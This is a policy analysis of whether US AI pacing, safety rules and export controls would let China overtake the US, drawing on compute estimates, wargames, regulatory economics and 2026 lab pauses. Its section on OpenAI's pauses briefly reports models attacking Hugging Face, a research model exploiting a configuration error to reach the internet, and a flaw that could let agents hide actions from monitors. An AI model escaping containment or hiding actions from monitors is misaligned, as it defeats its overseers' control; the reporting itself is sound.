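Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about three times as powerful as Huawei's best, down from roughly ten times in 2018. China also has to make advanced chips in quantity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend the group's scenario of a race in 2027 and 2028, expected significant Chinese production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States and its allies also withheld chipmaking equipment and components. If those dates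 are right, a limit lasting a year or two would end while China was still short of chips, but a limit lasting a decade would outlast the shortage.

Qian also argues that an American slowdown wouldn't give China the chips to turn its electricity into compute. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as an advantage. She doubts that a loss of researchers would matter in the time available. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

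### From safety rules to deep cuts

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of much milder measures. He looked at bills in California and New York and a federal proposal that would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that did similar testing had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a future model.

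People at AI companies told him that the larger costs would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would then be 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per halving, that reduction amounts to about three days.

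Alexander also considers a case in which his estimate is off by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. If each took 10 percent of the remaining compute, American companies would keep 35 percent of their compute and lose about five months. His conclusion therefore depends on there being few rules and on each taking little compute. He also thinks rules for ordinary users of AI could do more harm than safety rules for developers, because China hopes to win by using slightly weaker models in factories, schools and weapons. His example is a Colorado law that would require schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use discriminates.

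He argues that the same politicians and companies often accept a much greater loss elsewhere. According to IFP figures he cites, selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. By the same conversion, a drop from ten times to twice would shorten the American lead by about seven and a half months. Whether someone also opposes chip sales is a fair test of whether China is their reason for opposing safety rules, but a severe limit on developers would still shorten the lead by just as much.

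The AI Futures Project has proposed limits of that severity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for domestic regulation, which they say the government could start using with little preparation:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute going to customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety research whose code and results companies must publish (perhaps 25 percent).
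- A rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- A ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The last is less strict than it sounds, because a company that used its full allowance every month would run an 11 percent risk over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider this system the best in principle and the hardest to run well, because assessors would have to put numbers on risks that nobody knows how to measure.

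*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops the idea of moving compute away from capability research, with independent auditors checking where it goes. Larsen and Dean use the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on improving capabilities. They estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does most AI research.

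Applying the 3.25-month conversion to these proposals shows how widely they differ. The larger cuts start from Larsen and Dean's 64 percent.

| Measure | Share of previous research compute left | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, on Alexander's estimate | 98 percent | 0.1 |
| Capability research capped at 15 percent of compute | 23 percent | 6.8 |
| 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety | 8 percent at most | 12 |

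The conversion's 6.8 months are an estimate of how far a laboratory falls back. Larsen and Dean's longer estimate, a year, is for the delay in when AI starts to improve itself rapidly, which depends on a long series of experiments. If their year is right and the American lead is 6.5 months, the United States stays ahead only if the cap also delays China by more than five and a half months. Lifland and colleagues expect American pacing to delay China too, but they don't say by how much.

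IFP proposes a milder measure. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and move people and compute away from them only once a company passed a set threshold. Those resources would go to safety research or to wider use of existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so the effect on the American lead could be small, and the measure might not satisfy those who want pacing to gain several years.

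### Compute as research speed

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead of a few months matters less than America's advantage in compute. He puts that advantage at about 9 to 1 nationally and 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. As AI takes over more of the research, extra compute provides extra researchers as well as extra experiments. These researchers can't all work usefully in parallel, so he estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed.

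The AI Futures Project found similar diminishing returns in an extreme case. In its model, a workforce of AI researchers a thousand times as large as the human one, each as good as the best human researchers, sped up progress by a factor of only 25 because the laboratory had no more chips for experiments. In both estimates, speed grows very roughly with the square root of the resource added.

If so, an American laboratory could give up more than 70 percent of its research compute and still move as fast as a Chinese one of equal capability. With only a quarter of its compute, it would be about 7 percent slower than the Chinese laboratory and would lose less than a month over a year. The earlier calculation gave a loss of 6.5 months because it assumed that compute determines how far along a laboratory is, while this one assumes that compute determines how fast it moves. Both are probably true,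 since a cut would set back the next training run at once and slow the research that leads to later ones.

The measured American lead has been fairly steady since 2023, which fits poorly with Parrack's calculation. If American laboratories were already working at nearly twice the speed, the lead should have grown. Chinese laboratories may have kept up by drafting behind American ones, or AI may not yet do enough of the research for Parrack's ratio to apply.

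Parrack also considers the benefit of the compute that laboratories wouldn't use for research. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in business and defence. If China put half its compute into research, and American laboratories together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to run its models (8.5 units to China's 0.5). This is a reasonable answer to fears about commerce or defending computer networks, but it doesn't help much if one side's models are so much better that the number of AI workers stops mattering.

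He adds that pacing might not delay development. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. He also thinks that laboratories could use the time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise give China much of the lead overnight. The argument about setbacks rests mainly on one company's bad year, and limiting compute would not guarantee fewer accidents. But it does show that pacing should be compared with actual development, including its interruptions.

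### How a slowdown could lose the lead

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Someone who agrees with him has good reason to distrust the reassuring calculations, starting with the compute ratio.

A ratio of 16 or nine to one describes China's compute as it is now, divided among competing companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the American leaders. It finds that China had enough to match training runs on about 100,000 chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling its compute in 2026 and gathers 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one project, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 percent. If the American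 project then gave up half of its compute, it would have 7.5 to 10 percent, no more than the Chinese project. At the end of 2026, China's leading developers were still separate companies, but an American slowdown could give Beijing a reason to combine them.

In AI research, the work that matters most, the American lead may also be shorter than it looks. In Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), 101 forecasters put the expected American lead on January 1, 2027, at about three months in general capability and 2.4 months on a test of AI research skills. By the earlier arithmetic, halving compute once would set the US back by more than that. These forecasts date from October 2025 or earlier and now look low compared with most measurements, but it would be a gamble to adopt a limit that is safe only if they are wrong.

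Automated research creates a worse problem because it might make small leads grow. Hypothetically, if a model past some threshold tripled the speed of AI research, and American companies reached that threshold 6.5 months before Chinese ones, the Americans would be 19.5 months of ordinary progress past it when the Chinese companies reached it, assuming no limits on either side.

Now suppose American companies have to wait nine months before using such a model for research, while Chinese companies use theirs at once. When the wait ends, the American companies are nine months of ordinary progress past the threshold. The Chinese companies have spent 6.5 months reaching it and 2.5 months moving at triple speed, which puts them 7.5 months past it. The American lead has fallen to 1.5 months of ordinary progress, which either side could now cover in two weeks at triple speed. After a 12-month wait,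 China would be ahead.

The United States could keep its lead under different assumptions. If China had too little compute to do more than double its speed, the Americans would be four months ahead at the end of the nine-month wait. If weaker American models also delayed China's arrival at the threshold by two months, and China then tripled its speed, the Americans would be 7.5 months ahead. But a government would have to decide on the wait before it knew any of these numbers. As IFP notes, the evidence on acceleration is still mixed. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI had found no speedup by August 2026. Full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, which would prevent small leads from growing.

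If China drew level, it could no longer draft behind American laboratories and would have to find the next improvements itself. AI Under Heaven quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it "will forever be a follower". This is a reason to expect Chinese progress to slow near the front. It is less reassuring if an American halt is long, because Chinese laboratories already do original work and would have years to do more.

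Some supporters of a slowdown agree that the American lead is too short. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's view, reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the United States is ahead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He therefore treats a unilateral pause as a short first step, and the projections matter to his plan mainly as estimates of how long that pause could safely last.

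### What people do in wargames

All these projections depend on assumptions about how China would respond, whereas in a wargame, people playing the two governments choose for themselves. The best-known series on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams representing states and technology companies decide what to research and how to treat one another, and facilitators rule on the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes 43 games played over four years.

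One account of AI wargames found that races were destabilising and that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them hold. Cyber security and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Because the account draws on the facilitators' experience, it is better evidence of what can happen in these games than of how often players race or cooperate. It is weak evidence against the claim that rivals never restrain themselves, since people playing rivals sometimes agreed to do so.

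In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as senior American officials facing a crisis that involves advanced AI. The exercises are useful for learning what a president's advisers would want to know and where they would disagree. They can't show how Beijing would react to an American limit on AI, because the scenario sets China's actions in advance.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, the scenario that *Why America Wins* defends, so the group's projections and games are not independent evidence. If players in those games raced, their choices may have helped shape a scenario in which governments race, and its readers may then race in later games.

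Even a much larger set of wargames would not show how likely China would be to slow down. Designers choose how fast AI improves, how visible its dangers are and whether inspections work, and game theory suggests that these factors determine whether countries race or hold back. Players simulate years in an afternoon and face no consequences if their country loses. When an American plays a Chinese leader, the result also reflects disputed American beliefs about China.

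Wargames could show more about the effect of a single change if organisers ran the same scenario many times, with an American compute limit in half of the games and none in the others, and had specialists on Chinese politics play the Chinese government. A consistent difference between the two halves would show only how informed people expect China to respond, but that would be better than having the designers decide the response in advance.

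## What happened when governments regulated and companies delayed

The designers of a wargame decide how much a limit sets back the side that adopts it. Economists have measured how much real rules set companies back, mostly by comparing companies that a rule covered with similar companies that it didn't. Their best evidence comes from privacy and pollution rules. American AI companies also held back models and interrupted training several times in 2026, but those episodes were short, and their effects can't be measured the same way because there is no comparable company that carried on.

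A rule's effect on foreign competition depends largely on whether it covers sales or production. A rule on what companies may sell in a market also binds foreign sellers, so it gives them no advantage there, but a rule on how companies produce things at home doesn't bind foreign producers. Europe's privacy and AI laws mostly cover sales, while an American limit on training would cover production, like a limit on factory smoke.

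### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals by European and American technology ventures before and after that date. Relative to American ventures, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

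These figures cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would apply the law. They also don't separate investment that disappeared from investment that moved to the United States. If Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe has 90 to America's 110, or 18 percent fewer, although it has lost only 10 percent of its own deals. The comparison therefore overstates Europe's loss when deals move, but it is closer to the right measure for a race, because a project that moves to a rival weakens one side and strengthens the other.

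*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to study the effects of the GDPR. It found that European firms cut their data storage by 26 percent and their computation by 15 percent relative to similar American firms, and estimated that the law had made data about 20 percent more expensive. Using the earlier estimate that each halving of compute sets a frontier laboratory back 3.25 months, a 15 percent loss would set it back about three weeks. This is only a rough idea of scale, because the firms in the study were doing ordinary business computing.

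The effect on new products was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps left the store and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but some of those that never appeared would probably have become popular.

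None of this shows unregulated foreign companies taking over, since the GDPR also applied to American and Chinese apps with European users. Google did gain in one market, but it had to obey the law too. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent, and that Google's share of what remained grew. Google was big enough to bear the cost of complying. A safety rule for every frontier model sold in America might likewise favour the large American laboratories, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model for use in China.

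### Pollution havens and the Porter hypothesis

Limits on pollution are a closer parallel to limits on training, because a factory can escape them by moving. The pollution-haven hypothesis is that strict rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) tested this on American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 hardest-hit industries, regulation accounted for more than half of the growth in trade.

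Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied companies instead of industries. American air-quality rules were stricter in some counties than others, so she compared multinationals whose plants faced different rules. The rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The companies did not favour developing countries, which they should have done if they were simply looking for the weakest rules.

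So leakage does happen, but it is usually modest. In a 2017 review of this research, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules can harm trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in heavily polluting industries, but that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce. An AI safety rule that took 1 or 2 percent of a laboratory's budget would resemble the rules in these studies, but no one can work out the effect of a halt by scaling up the response to a small rise in costs. Relocation also matters less for AI than for steel, because Chinese laboratories already exist and could overtake American ones even if no American company moved.

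The business scholar Michael Porter argued that regulation can help the companies it binds. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) claimed that well-designed rules push companies to find better methods, which sometimes save more than the cost of complying. Economists distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, that rules cause innovation, from a strong version, that the regulated companies become more competitive.

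The weak version has decent support. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched companies covered by Europe's carbon market with similar companies whose plants were too small to be covered. The carbon market raised the covered companies' patenting of low-carbon technology by up to 10 percent and did not reduce their other patenting. There is much less evidence for the strong version. Applied to AI, the weak version predicts that restraint will produce more safety research, which is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the restrained laboratory will also stay ahead.

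### The EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, places duties on anyone who offers a covered system in the EU, wherever they built it. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't cap how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use.

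There seems to be no causal study of the AI Act's effect on investment comparable to those on GDPR. Europe was far behind the United States in AI investment before the Act existed, so its present position proves little about the Act's effect. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties on general-purpose models began. That shows large investments were still possible, but not how many the law discouraged.

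Delayed releases are also hard to attribute to the AI Act. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was about training on Europeans' personal data, which GDPR governs. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Europeans did wait longer for some American products, but removing the AI Act alone might not have shortened the wait much.

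In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about a month, which provides a cleaner test of what happens when a country loses access to a model. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians used more tools to bypass internet blocks. They regained access within days, but it would be much harder to get around a restriction on a large training run.

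Fear of falling behind helped to weaken the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the rules on "high-risk" uses such as health care and critical infrastructure, citing the finding that GDPR had made data 20 percent more expensive. In November the European Commission proposed moving those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, and the EU postponed them in 2026. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so the delay mainly helped businesses that build or use AI for sensitive tasks and did little for frontier developers, most of which are American.

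### When foreign companies adopt the rules

A strict rule can also spread abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies have to meet a large market's standards to sell there, and they often apply those standards everywhere because separate versions cost more. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and found this effect with GDPR. Even sites aimed at people outside the EU, which the law did not cover, reduced their connections to outside technology suppliers.

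Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in this way (*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

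The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting customers in the regulated market. A Chinese developer of open-weight models has less to lose by staying out of that market, and a developer that builds for the Chinese army has nothing to lose. A government with a large market can therefore spread a testing requirement abroad more easily than a limit on what laboratories build.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

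The American delays of 2026 involved frontier laboratories. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against use in hacking. In the meantime, Anthropic used the first model for its own work and gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

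Those partners could confirm that Mythos was good at finding flaws in software, but outsiders had to trust Anthropic on most of its other claims about the model. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word, though he thought its public demonstrations and the cooperation of large technology companies made a bluff unlikely. Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group gained access despite the restriction on the day the company announced the model.

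Chinese competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) counted five Chinese launches in eight weeks between June and early August, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on benchmarks. But in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded in July, the host still described Kimi K3 as "pre-Mythos" in hacking ability.

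In October Anthropic said that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a model this capable, but only four months after the public could use one. Because of that delay, the American lead looks half as long when measured from public release. Nobody knows whether GLM-5.3 would have been as good, or arrived sooner, if Anthropic had sold Mythos in February and Chinese laboratories had been able to learn from it.

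Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic of the company's safety record, so he had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice. The lead was also in products customers could buy, and Anthropic may have lost more of it to OpenAI than to anyone in China.

### An order from Washington

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that same month after a government request, according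 to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's claim that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its claim is not neutral. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company was already offering them. Eighteen days without sales is too short to show whether customers would have moved to Chinese models for good. The order also did not require Anthropic to stop training.

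A month later, after the launch of Kimi K3, Trump told reporters that he didn't want to restrict American companies so much that they came second to China. Chinese releases may therefore have affected American restraint more than the other way around.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted training twice after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold then, but that smaller training and testing continued so staff could check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its most capable models would add about 20 percent to the compute those models used.

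The extra compute may set OpenAI back more than the pause. If every job needed 20 percent more compute and the total stayed the same, OpenAI would have about 83 percent of its former capacity. If halving its capacity would set it back 3.25 months, this loss would set it back nearly four weeks. The actual delay should be shorter, since not every job uses a monitored model.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, three weeks later. A foreign government that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have relied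 on the company's announcements to know when training restarted.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

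The pause led to useful security findings, as the weak version of Porter's hypothesis would predict. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems before training resumed, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions.

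Chinese developers released 16 models in September, according to *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site. Developers need months to train and test a major model, so they must have started most of these well before OpenAI paused, and the releases don't show that China exploited the pause. Any Chinese response to the 11-day pause would appear later, in budgets or the next round of training, and would be hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

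OpenAI itself recovered quickly. On September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and charged 20 percent less per token than before. A review of AI in November 2026 by Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists that model alongside new ones from Google, Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu.

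### Anthropic's postponed training run

OpenAI paused because of accidents, but Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January without one. Amodei said the company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights, and that it might extend the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. They include some of its senior technical leaders, so the transfer could slow the company for longer than six weeks.

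Anthropic took two other steps along with the delay. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

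Tech Trenches, a hostile critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new run begin. The best evidence for the delay is the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors in that filing that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something in its schedule. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

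METR had staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, but they left a month before the announcement, and the essay does not say that anyone will check the 14-day wait. Zvi adds that laboratories have not given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This problem would be far greater with Chinese inspectors than with American evaluators whom the company invited.

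Anthropic kept selling and launching products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its shares rose by 7 or 8 percent on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors saw little cost in the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

According to Parekh, Amodei said that the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that China seldom trails them by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but a six-week delay at one company would not shorten the lead by that much, because the lead depends on whichever American laboratory is in front. If Anthropic is first and OpenAI is two weeks behind, a six-week delay at Anthropic shortens the American lead by two weeks. The delays of single companies are therefore weak evidence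 of what would happen under a rule that slowed all of them together.

### Whether competitors held back too

Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, but it did not announce a matching delay in pretraining.

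This influence is likely to be weaker in China, where laboratories compete less for the same staff. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who had visited several of them, said that researchers there planned to make their models only as safe as the law required, because they were short of compute. If this one visitor's impression is accurate, American companies' voluntary restraint would affect Chinese laboratories mainly if it led Beijing to change the law.

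Her colleagues disagreed about whether Beijing would stop a Chinese model as dangerous as Mythos before its release. Aqib Zakaria saw no official system for catching such a model and expected it simply to appear. Irene Zhang doubted that regulators would be surprised, since they are probably in close contact with the labs. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 when Anthropic compared it with Mythos, which fits Zakaria's expectation better.

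Some Chinese companies have become less open for commercial reasons rather than out of caution. In August Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only by subscription, without benchmark scores. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* interprets this as a way to tie customers to Alibaba's other products.

The delays of 2026 were also too short for existing measurements to detect their effect on the American lead. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and stopped only part of its work. Normal progress over 25 days is less than one point on Epoch AI's index, while the margin of error for a single Chinese model was about four points. A change in the lead would have to be several times larger to stand out from noise, and linking it to the pauses would still require a comparison with similar laboratories that had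 not paused.

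## What chip export controls did to Chinese development

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, whereas the American delays of 2026 lasted weeks. These export controls are the longest test so far of whether regulation can slow a country's AI industry. Unlike a pause, they apply to another country's companies, which have a strong incentive to evade them.

### The supply chain and the rules

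Only a few countries can make the best AI chips or the equipment that produces them. Nvidia and other American companies design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. South Korean and American companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chips data fast enough that they don't sit idle. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The US government can therefore restrict the chips, the machines that make them, or both. If it restricted only the chips, China could buy the machines and make its own chips.

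The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. The Netherlands had already kept EUV machines out of China, and in 2023 it and Japan began requiring export licences for some less advanced equipment. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. That rule was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

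Policy then loosened. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The outgoing Biden administration had issued the rule that January, and it would have created a worldwide licensing system. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the newest, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

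Throughout this period, Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, was meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Existing centres have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

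### Evidence that the controls hold China back

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* estimates that China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. These figures show a severe shortage, but the controls didn't cause all of it, because China was already well behind in chipmaking in 2022.

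Chinese companies have linked the shortage to the controls more directly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." He expected it to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to The Standard's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centres.

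Executives usually have little reason to tell investors that their products will be late, though they can use the rule to excuse delays with other causes. Chinese academics quoted in state media said the rule would not curb the steady development of Chinese AI. Anthropic suspects that such claims are aimed at American policymakers, but it has its own reasons for wanting people to believe the controls work.

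Buying Chinese chips instead is difficult. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Quality has been a problem too. A 2025 column in the Taipei Times says DeepSeek delayed a model that year because it was trying to train it on Huawei's chips.

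### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers have used many chips that the United States did not intend them to have. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

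Renting chips abroad was often legal and easier to do at scale. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provided a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. That third equaled about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Most of the overseas sites that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants are in Johor, Malaysia.

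Before the November rule, IFP projected that China's total compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, with the rented part growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. If the rule stopped all renting and changed nothing else, China's supply would fall to 3.6 million and then rise to 6 million by the end of 2027. That would be about 30 percent more compute than China had before the rule, compared with 91 percent more if there had been no rule.

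The rule will probably stop only some of the renting. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each tenth of China's rented compute will delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would therefore delay it by five to six months. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in model quality than in getting chips, because Chinese laboratories can still learn from American models. If each halving of compute causes a delay of 3.25 months, as estimated earlier, losing all of its rented compute, which is a third of its frontier compute, would set China back by about two months.

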